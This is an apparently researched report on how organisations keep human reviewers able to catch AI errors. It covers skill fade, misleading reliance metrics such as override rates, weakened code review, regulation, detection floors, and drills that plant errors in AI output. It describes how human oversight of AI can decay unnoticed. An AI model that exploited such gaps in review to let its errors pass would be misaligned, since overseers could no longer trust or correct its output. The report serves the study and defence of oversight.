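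In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a similar danger for a whole society. If accurate AI recommendations discourage people from learning for themselves, general knowledge can eventually disappear even though everyone receives good personal advice. An organisation that had let its own skill fade might then be unable to hire people who still have it.

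### Precise thresholds from very little data

These models show that a low-skill state can be hard to leave, but not that any real organisation is in one. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, and Caosun and Aral's numerical examples are illustrative.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimate how capable AI can become before human skill collapses. In their model, people delegate more as AI becomes more capable, and learning requires both practice and existing skill, so someone who has lost nearly all their skill relearns very slowly. Human capability stays above 80 percent of its maximum while AI capability is below 0.80, where 1 means expert level, but falls to 16 percent when AI capability reaches 0.90. They place the critical threshold near 0.85 and estimate from exam-style benchmarks that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

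The model's forgetting rates come from four fields, each with one observed loss of skill. Some rate will exactly fit any single loss over a known period, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates have "zero degrees of freedom".

The rate for medicine comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result may not reflect forgetting at all. Park and colleagues treat the fall in detection as a 21 percent loss of capability over 12 weeks, or about 2 percent a week. If the loss continued at that rate for a year, the doctors would find adenomas in only about 10 percent of unaided procedures. Neither the Norwegian trial nor the three-year follow-up by Okumura's team found such a decline.

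The figure for pilots depends on an even bolder assumption. In a simulator study, 38 percent of pilots failed basic tests of situation awareness. Park and colleagues count this as a 38 percent loss of capability because they assume that nearly all the pilots would once have passed.

In their larger test, Park and colleagues fit the model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fits well with only three parameters, but schools changed in many other ways over those years, and most of the scores predate modern chatbots. The researchers accept that the data cannot establish a cause, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model. The threshold is not a sound basis for deciding when an AI system has become too capable to use safely.

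### What would break the loop

The loop depends on both fading skill and hidden errors, so an organisation can interrupt it at several points. One is whether reviewers need expertise to get value from the AI. If they do, they and their employer have a reason to maintain that expertise. Caosun and Aral suggest that a rough sign of this is experienced staff using the tool more than juniors do for the same task. Heavier use by juniors suggests that the tool is replacing judgement.

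Training can also replace the practice that reviewers lose to AI. Gan and Gan note that simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. Here, the training has to cover the errors that the checker normally handles, because reviewers stop practising on those. A successful programme could prevent the predicted loss of skill altogether.

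Calculators are an encouraging precedent. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. This may be partly because students who use them still get mathematics lessons. An employee who hands a task to AI may get no equivalent training.

Finally, errors may come to light through their outcomes, without any help from the reviewers. Suppose that 30 percent of the errors reviewers miss later lead to a complaint. Returning to the system that makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs:

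| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in review | 160 | 80 |
| Errors revealed by complaints | 12 | 36 |
| All known errors | 172 | 116 |

Complaints triple when the reviewers get worse, which gives managers a warning that the review figures do not. But the total number of known errors still falls by a third, so an organisation that combines complaints and review findings will see an apparent improvement.

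## How organisations measure their reliance on AI

The easiest way to measure reliance on AI is to use records the software already keeps, such as how often people open it and how often they accept its advice. These records show how much people use the AI, but not whether anyone would notice if it were wrong. Other common measures give a better indication of this, but each misses something.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
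|---|---|---|
| Usage | How many people use the AI, how often and at what cost | Whether they could do the work without it |
| Acceptance and override rates | How often reviewers keep or change its output | Whether they were right to |
| Agreement | How often people and the AI give the same answer | Errors they share, and whether people copied the AI |
| Accuracy monitoring | How often outputs or final decisions match a reference answer | Errors in the reference, and what the people contributed |
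| Error and incident counts | Faults that somebody found and reported | Faults that nobody recognised |
| Audits | Errors that auditors recognise in a sample | Errors outside the sample or beyond the auditors' skill |
| Staff surveys | Trust, confidence and opinions about skill | Actual reliance and actual skill |
| Dependency maps | Which services stop if the AI does | Whether the fallback would work, and AI that keeps running but gives wrong advice |

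Some of these figures can improve while the reviewers get worse at their job. If a hospital upgrades its CT program, the signed reports may become more accurate even as radiologists lose the ability to read scans alone. Agreement between the radiologists and the program may rise too, which is reassuring if the radiologists reached their answers without seeing the program's first, but means little otherwise.

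Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that survey ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. The programmers in the coding-agent experiment were usually confident in the defective code they had approved.

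A dependency map helps with planning, but it can give false reassurance about what staff are able to do. The hospital's map might show that scan reporting would continue without the CT program because radiologists would take over. Gan and Gan ask what establishes that the staff named in such a plan can still recognise the relevant errors. The map can't show this, because it lists who would do the work but not how well.

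### Two meanings of a 5 percent override rate

Suppose that reviewers in two organisations each see 1,000 outputs and override 50 of them. Both have an override rate of 5 percent.

| | Good system, careful review | Poor system, neglectful review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 44 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 4 | 160 |

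The careful reviewers catch 91 percent of the errors and the neglectful ones catch 20 percent. Examining the overrides would not reveal this, because 40 of the 50 were justified in each organisation. The organisations differ in how many errors remain among the 950 outputs their reviewers accepted, so an audit has to sample those as well. A minimum override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting outputs at random.

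### Telling deference from lack of skill

Researchers can learn more about reliance by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the correct answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep the correct answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

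To apply them to the two organisations, suppose that every decision has two possible answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", and that nobody changes an answer that matches the AI's. The poor system's reviewers now have two columns, one for each reason they might miss errors.

| | Good system, careful reviewers | Poor system, deferential reviewers | Poor system, unskilled reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
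| AI wrong, reviewer right at first | 42 | 160 | 50 |
| Reviewer kept the right answer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | 95% | 25% | 80% |
| AI right, reviewer wrong at first | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewer switched to the right answer | 90 | 90 | 190 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 4 | 160 | 160 |

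All three groups override 5 percent of outputs. The deferential reviewers initially had the right answer in 160 of the 200 cases where the AI was wrong, but they kept it in only 40, which gives a relative self-reliance of 25 percent. The unskilled reviewers let through just as many errors, but they initially had the right answer in only 50 cases.

Relative self-reliance would give the unskilled reviewers a high score, 80 percent, because it leaves out the 150 errors they could not see. If reviewers lose skill over the years, the measure leaves out more errors, and the score can stay high while their checking gets worse. An organisation that uses this measure therefore also needs to track how accurate reviewers' first answers are.

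Simpler measures can't distinguish deference from lack of skill. One is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. It is 81 percent for the deferential reviewers and 80 percent for the unskilled ones.

The two relative measures also need to be read together, because someone who always ignored the AI would score 100 percent on relative self-reliance and zero on relative AI reliance. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, makes the related point that people who resist all advice are protected from bad advice but lose the benefit of good advice. Liu also calculates each ratio only for people who had at least one relevant case. With a very accurate AI, a reviewer may see so few errors that the ratio for those cases is missing or depends on two or three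 decisions.

Both measures are harder to use at work than in a laboratory. The organisation has to know the right answers, which it often doesn't, and reviewers have to record a judgement before they see the advice. People answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. If software displays its advice immediately, there is no first answer to compare. Even a first answer only approximates unaided performance, because people who know that the AI's answer is coming may try less hard.

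Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures either. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, 10 measured relative AI reliance and 9 measured relative self-reliance. The two relative reliance measures are probably less common in the field as a whole, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or online workers. Raees and Papangelis also describe how reliance develops over time as under-explored.

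### Twice the output and a steady revert rate

The usual figures can look good while human checking declines, as happened at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review, and merging adds it to the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

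The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase is due to AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers made more reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), but reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

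Code review changed a great deal over the same period.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 100 pull requests it used to produce, about 11 went without human review. It now produces 310, and about 99 go without, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were still reviewing some pull requests carefully. But the median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approving roughly twice as many as before without comment.

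The steady revert rate is weak evidence of quality. Developers revert a change only if somebody finds a fault and decides to undo it. If fewer people look for faults, the rate can stay flat while more faults remain, just as recorded errors can fall when reviewers lose skill. Reverts also take time to appear, so when output is growing quickly, this month's reverts may come from an earlier, smaller set of changes. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. As developers used AI more, their bug fixes grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for their pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no data on which bugs these were, so the fixes may have dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

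Some evidence suggests that quality held up. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers apparently did not approve code without scrutiny just because AI had written it. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would have missed. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out more defects, more incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

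They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also suggest that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer look at. These steps would improve on counting pull requests, but they still measure activity. A reviewer may read a change closely and approve it without comment, or comment on a variable name and miss a serious fault.

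This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often somebody other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in public AI research code from 224 organisations. The rate stayed at around 80 percent for changes with no sign of AI use, and was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points for changes with such signs.

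Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once. It fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. By the end of the period, 17 percent of pull requests contained detectable signs of AI, so some of the changes in the comparison group probably involved AI too.

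The researchers did not ask organisations in either study what they track internally. They reconstructed the decline in human review from code repositories, and the decline did not show up in the software company's own metric.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent. Article 14 covers the design of these systems, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, these organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system operates, report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

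These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the same dates for Article 26 as for Article 14, December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that installs a hiring program in 2026 could therefore use it for years without either article applying. The regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now need only take measures to support that understanding.

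Neither article requires anyone to test how well the overseers perform without the system, or whether their performance is declining. The strictest check in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule doesn't specify how many false matches they should be able to catch.

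An organisation could easily treat such requirements as paperwork. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with how long the errors described earlier lasted. The faults in the heart-risk calculator lasted about seven years, so six months of records would not have shown when they began.

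The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Gan and Gan note that it already covers staff proficiency, training, oversight processes and ongoing evaluation. They propose tying those activities to a specific claim that an organisation could test, for example that its staff can catch half of all dosing errors throughout the month it would take to replace a failed checker.

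In 2011, a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7 gave US banks guidance on the risks of the models they use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the two other federal banking regulators adopted the same text. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". But the accounting firm KPMG says regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law.

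The new guidance covers conventional AI models, such as one that scores loan applications, but explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore offers no direct help to a bank whose staff check AI-written credit reports. The regulators said in April they planned to ask for information about these newer systems.

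Many rules assume competent oversight without testing it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Green found that they relied on people to catch algorithms' mistakes but rarely cited evidence that people could do so. Green proposes that a government agency should have to produce such evidence, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. This would stop some bad systems at the outset. But reviewers who pass a test when a system is introduced may fail it five years later, so the agency would have to keep repeating the test.

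### How often pilots fly by hand

Aviation regulators recognised that pilots were losing manual flying skills but had trouble measuring the loss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA also could not easily determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

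A complete record of manual flying would have given the FAA only part of the information it lacked, because it would have measured practice rather than ability. Recognising a failed instrument was one of the pilots' weak points in Casner's simulator study. To find out whether pilots were getting worse at it, the FAA would have needed to test them repeatedly over the years without the automation's help.

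## Relying on performance and relying on resilience

An organisation relies on performance when it uses a system because average results are better with it than with the alternatives. It relies on resilience when it uses a system because the organisation could notice a failure, keep working to an acceptable standard, and recover before the harm became serious. For example, an airline may depend on its autopilots because flights are safer on average with them than without them, because its pilots could notice a failure, keep flying and land, or for both reasons.

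A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose a CT program finds 99 percent of bleeds in a hospital where nobody can read an unmarked scan anymore. The hospital can rely on the program's performance, but it has no resilience. In another hospital, radiologists read each scan before they see the program's result, and the program hardly ever finds a bleed they missed. They would soon notice if the program began making errors, and the hospital could switch it off at any time. That hospital is resilient, but the program helps very few of its patients.

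The distinction between relying on performance and relying on resilience draws on resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep working when conditions go beyond what they planned for, though neither phrase is a standard term. Even in this field "resilience" has several meanings, which David Woods sorted into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience* (2015). Some people mean rebounding from a shock, and others mean building a system that can absorb a wider range of disruptions. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) says that in resilience engineering it means a capacity to adapt that lets a system continue to function when challenged. The working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* includes adjustments that an organisation makes before, during and after a disruption.

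A claim of resilience has to specify the task and the kind of failure it covers. Liu points out that the same person can be resilient in one AI-assisted task and vulnerable in another. Similarly, a hospital that copes well when its CT program crashes may cope badly when the program keeps running but misses small bleeds.

### Average loss and a detection floor

Gan and Gan express a similar distinction mathematically. The organisations in their simulation care only about average results, so each keeps the level of skill that minimises

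cost of practice and training + expected harm from missed errors

An organisation can also set a detection floor, a minimum share of errors that its staff must catch whenever the automated checker is unavailable:

share of errors caught without the checker ≥ floor

Expected harm gives little weight to rare interruptions because it multiplies the damage from each by a small probability, but the floor applies no matter how rare they are.

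Over the long simulated history described earlier, the organisation with the best checker misses fewer errors overall than the one with the weakest, but more during interruptions. If 10,000 errors arrive evenly over time, a fifth of them fall in interruptions, and the two organisations miss roughly these numbers:

| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Missed while the checker works (8,000 errors) | 1,040 | 54 |
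| Missed during interruptions (2,000 errors) | 460 | 826 |
| All missed errors | 1,500 | 880 |

About 94 percent of the misses at the organisation with the best checker happen during interruptions, so its advantage depends on errors not being much more common at those times. Gan and Gan warn that they might be, for example if a software change both disables the checker and introduces new faults. With the miss rates in the table, the organisation with the weakest checker would do better overall if more than about 40 percent of errors arrived during interruptions, which would require errors to be about 2.7 times as frequent then as at other times.

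The timing of an interruption could also be deliberate. Gan and Gan note that a strategic attacker would start one after a long period without trouble, when staff who relied on the best checker are at their weakest.

They also calculate the cost of a 50 percent floor. In the figures below, every organisation starts with the same amount of skill, and the units of cost are arbitrary.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
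|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 1.835 | 1.203 | 0.701 |
| Extra cost of the floor | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| Total with the floor | 1.835 | 1.203 | 0.807 |

The floor adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them would keep enough skill anyway. It adds about 15 percent with the best checker, but the total cost is still a third lower than with the middle checker. In this model, the cheapest way to meet the floor is therefore to adopt the best checker and pay for the training.

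The same floor would be a greater burden on an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors, because it would otherwise keep less skill. The extra burden would be 0.030, 0.117 and 0.190 with the three checkers. Companies whose mistakes mostly hurt other people may therefore have the most reason to resist a floor.

Setting a floor does not require estimating how often the checker will fail, which an organisation can seldom learn from its own history. But a floor of 50 percent still lets half the errors through. To catch 90 percent without raising more false alarms, staff would need about 3.4 times as much task-specific skill. The calculation also covers only one kind of error and only one part of resilience, keeping the work going. It leaves out both noticing the failure and the surprises that interest Woods.

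### Why uptime says little about readiness

Suppose one checker is down every Friday and another is down for ten weeks in a row each year. Both are available about 80 percent of working time. Staff who use the first work without it every week, while staff who use the second can go most of a year without having to. However, training that starts when the checker fails and takes a month to have any effect could help during a ten-week failure, but would be too late for a one-day failure.

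Gan and Gan kept interruptions at 20 percent of the time but made them longer and less frequent. When failures were independent from one period to the next, a first unit of skill had a benefit of 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. When interruptions tended to persist, the benefit was 1.98 while the checker worked and 4.38 once it had failed. The organisation therefore had less reason to build skill before a failure and much more reason to rebuild it afterwards, when training came too late to protect the first decisions.

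With AI, the uptime figure may itself be misleading. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) discusses how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority applies its operational resilience rules to AI as it does to other technology. Firms usually think of a disruption as an outage, and they breach their tolerance when it lasts too long. But a program that promptly gives every loan applicant the wrong score has no outage, and a bank that measures only whether the program responded would record perfect availability. Engineers call it a "grey failure" when a component is neither fully working nor fully broken, and the paper argues that AI normally fails this way.

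### A promise to retrain is not a reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its staff if the checker ever fails. Whether this protects anyone depends on how long the training takes and how much skill people lose in the meantime.

In an example from Gan and Gan, staff need a skill level of 1 to meet the floor. They lose 10 percent of their skill in each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Existing skill therefore has to cover the current decision and the next three. If staff start at exactly 1, they meet the requirement once and then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To be at 1 for the fourth decision, they have to start at

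1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting skill is the requirement divided by the share of skill that survives each period, once for every period after the first that staff must cover alone. The amount grows quickly if help takes longer or skill fades faster:

| New training first helps after | Starting skill needed, 10% lost per period | Starting skill needed, 15% lost per period |
|---|---|---|
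| 4 periods | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| 8 periods | 2.09 | 3.12 |
| 12 periods | 3.19 | 5.98 |

Under these rules, with a 50 percent floor, a 10 percent loss per period and a four-period wait, staff who catch exactly half of the errors on the first day would catch only about 41 percent by the fourth decision. They would have to start at about 60 percent to stay at or above the floor throughout. Staff could therefore meet the floor in a test on the day before the failure and still drop below it long before help arrived.

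The organisation needs a smaller reserve if people regain skill by checking unaided during the interruption, or if trainees partway through a course will finish in time. It can also arrange for qualified outsiders to arrive sooner. But a plan with no more detail than "staff will retrain" gives no reason to think the early decisions will be safe. Gan and Gan chose the rates of loss for illustration, and nobody has measured them for most AI-assisted work.

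### Buying detection with false alarms

During an interruption, reviewers can catch more errors without any extra skill by flagging outputs more readily. When the best checker in the simulation first fails, staff catch 21.5 percent of errors if they wrongly flag 5 percent of correct outputs and 50.6 percent if they wrongly flag 20 percent, according to Gan and Gan. For staff who used the middle checker, the same increase in false alarms raises the share of errors caught from 50.0 to 78.9 percent.

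The cost is easy to work out for 10,000 outputs of which 200 are wrong:

| Staff who relied on the best checker | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 43 | 101 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 490 | 1,960 |

Catching 58 more errors means holding up another 1,470 correct outputs, about 25 for each additional error. A hospital might accept that for a day if each objection only means asking a colleague to look at the scan, but it could hardly do so for months. It would need enough qualified colleagues to settle nearly 2,100 queries. False alarms can also do harm when they delay urgent treatment.

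Accepting the higher false-alarm rate also lowers the skill needed to meet a floor. A 90 percent floor requires a skill level of 8.31 with 5 percent false alarms, but 4.26 with 20 percent. Staff with the middle checker have a skill level of 2.46, so extra caution can make up for only some of the missing skill. It also works only if reviewers know that the checker has failed, because otherwise they would have no reason to change their threshold.

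### Does more automation make failures worse?

These calculations come from a model, but human-factors researchers have also studied how people perform when automation fails. They describe a system's degree of automation as low if it only gathers or analyses information and higher if it recommends an action or carries it out. Many of them expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work and reduce workload, but to make performance worse when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

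The main support for this trade-off is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014 and summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It also found that situation awareness fell as automation increased. On a scale from −1 (performance always fell as the degree of automation rose) to 1 (it always rose), the average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 after the automation broke down completely. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Losses were larger when the comparison included both systems that only analyse information and systems that recommend or choose an action. If that holds for AI, software that highlights part of a scan may leave people better prepared for a failure than software that names the diagnosis.

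Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks, so the effect might disappear among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures with different amounts of computer support and had to handle a relief valve that failed to close. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling the fault, and their measured situation awareness improved. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted whether experimental data could predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

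Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The valve had failed but the computerised procedures were still working, and they might well help a crew manage a broken valve. The study did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews it could have missed a real effect. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which plant readings were important, which an experienced operator could answer without knowing their current values. The crews also reported feeling more out of touch with the work when automation was higher.

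Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They repeated the analysis with two more scenarios, which made a real effect easier to detect, and again found no significant difference in performance. This weakens the objection about sample size, but more data of the same kind cannot resolve the objection that the support system never failed.

They returned to that problem in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In some of their aviation examples, the automation worked as designed but received wrong information from a sensor, much as the heart-risk calculator received wrong patient data. On this view, an experiment that only switches the automation off does not fairly test how people cope with failures in real work.

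Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. The laboratory evidence gives reason to expect more trouble when highly automated systems break down, but it does not show how large the effect is among trained crews. It also has little bearing on undetected errors. In the breakdowns that the meta-analysis counted, people had to take over because the automation had stopped. In the nuclear study, the crews were looking for a fault in the plant. A reviewer of AI advice has to recognise that the advice is wrong while the system appears to be working, which is closer to the situation of the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment.

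### When people are not the best protection

An organisation could try to preserve skill by refusing a better system, but that would also harm people. In the simulation, the organisation with the weakest checker misses 620 more errors out of 10,000 than the one with the best. If those are bleeds, the extra patients are harmed in ordinary weeks, when nothing has broken down and nobody is investigating. They matter as much as the patients who would be harmed in an interruption.

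People are also only one possible safeguard. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need to keep little or no human skill in reserve if it can use a second checker, safely postpone decisions, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. A bank whose loan-scoring program fails could delay its decisions for a week, which would probably protect applicants better than having out-of-practice staff score them by hand. A hospital cannot postpone a decision about a brain bleed, so it needs either a second program or people who can read the scan.

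A second automated aid helps only if it keeps working when the other one fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control, where a simple aid highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other. Adding this aid to a more advanced one could help people when only the advanced one failed. When both failed, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. Two AI products built on the same underlying model could easily fail together.

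Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, argue that detecting a problem has limited value if nobody has the authority to pause the system or send a case elsewhere. They also warn that a team may look well coordinated while every difficult case goes to the same specialist. If that specialist is away when the checker fails, the organisation may have nobody else with the expertise to step in.

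Managers may cut safeguards such as a spare checker or a day of unaided practice because these cost money and do not improve results in a year when nothing goes wrong. *Resilience* (2026), whose examples include the German railway Deutsche Bahn, describes organisations that reduced safety margins and fallbacks to improve their performance figures. This raised performance but made the organisations less resilient. In interviews, managers said these choices were rational because their pay rewarded performance.

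### What average results leave out

The case for relying on performance depends on the organisation knowing how well the system performs. In a simulation, the modeller knows about every error, so the 8.8 percent miss rate for the organisation with the best checker includes every missed error. A hospital knows only about the errors that someone has recognised. If there were another 500 errors that neither the checker nor the staff could recognise, the true miss rate would rise from 8.8 to 13.1 percent (1,380 of 10,500), but no figure based on recognised errors would change.

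An organisation that cares only about average results still needs some way to notice errors, since otherwise it can't tell whether the average is good. This is a stronger reason to preserve independent judgement than the chance of a breakdown, because it applies even to a system that never breaks down.

This does not mean that every reviewer must be able to do the whole job alone. The tumour registries in the mammography study revealed missed cancers whether or not the radiologist who read the scan could have found them. Where such outcome data exist, an organisation could use them to measure performance and let some routine skills fade, provided it has another way to keep the work going during a failure. There is no equivalent registry for rejected job applicants, so a company that says its hiring program works well needs some people who can still judge an application without seeing the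 score.

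## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still recognise a bad application, a wrong dose or a faulty line of code by planting some and counting how many they catch. Because it knows where the planted errors are, it can also count the ones that everybody missed, which it can't do with real errors.

### How a reliance drill works

Hunter and colleagues propose a reliance drill, which runs such a test during people's ordinary work with AI. The organisers first choose a mistake that a competent person would catch. It has to matter, but it can't be so glaring that everyone will notice it. If they aren't sure how serious a mistake to use, they can plant several of varying severity and see which ones people miss. They can edit the AI's output by hand or instruct a language model to make the mistake. With one such instruction, GPT-4o mini named the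 wrong heart condition when answering an exam question that it typically got right.

The organisers then weigh realism against risk. An unannounced drill during a normal day best shows how people behave, but it is safe only if someone can stop it before the false advice does harm. Afterwards, the organisers check whether anybody acted on the advice, repair any damage and debrief the participants. People who missed the error get a warning, and those who keep missing such errors also get a training course. If many people miss them, the organisation may need to add safeguards or even withdraw the AI.

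Hunter's main example is the program that drafts doctors' replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand would be a drill containing a small but important medical mistake. The email system would block the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and anyone who tried to send the faulty draft would learn of the mistake immediately. Doctors could suspend drills when a message was urgent.

Hunter and colleagues published this as a proposal, without trial data. They outlined a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI that gives one or two planted wrong answers, followed by feedback. The trial would test whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make students too sceptical to benefit from good advice.

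The closest test since then is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, apparently the study of AI-drafted messages mentioned earlier. According to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages and, on average, missed two-thirds of the four drafts that contained errors. The simulation measured detection, but not whether a drill improves it. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and people miss rare targets more often, so doctors might do worse if only one draft in a thousand were faulty.

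At that rate, drills provide little information about any one doctor. Someone who reviews 50 drafts a day for 220 days a year would see about 11 planted mistakes. A doctor who catches 80 percent of them on average would have a 91 percent chance of missing at least one during the year (1 − 0.8¹¹), so a single miss is a poor reason to label anyone over-reliant. A group of 20 such doctors would see about 220, enough for a useful estimate of the group's catch rate.

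### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get regular feedback, much like the short bursts of common targets that helped in Wolfe's experiments. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate on these images falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

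*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined whether the fake threat images look real. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of them. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to have a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with the threat in a bag. A screener who had learned to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose because most of the images look realistic, but they did not test whether it improves the detection of real threats.

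In undercover tests in the United States, government teams posing as passengers got weapons or fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 trials, according to Fortune (2015). This result isn't directly comparable with the 88 percent, because the teams tested the whole checkpoint, including pat-downs, in another country. But it does show that a good score on one step of a job may be a poor guide to performance on the rest.

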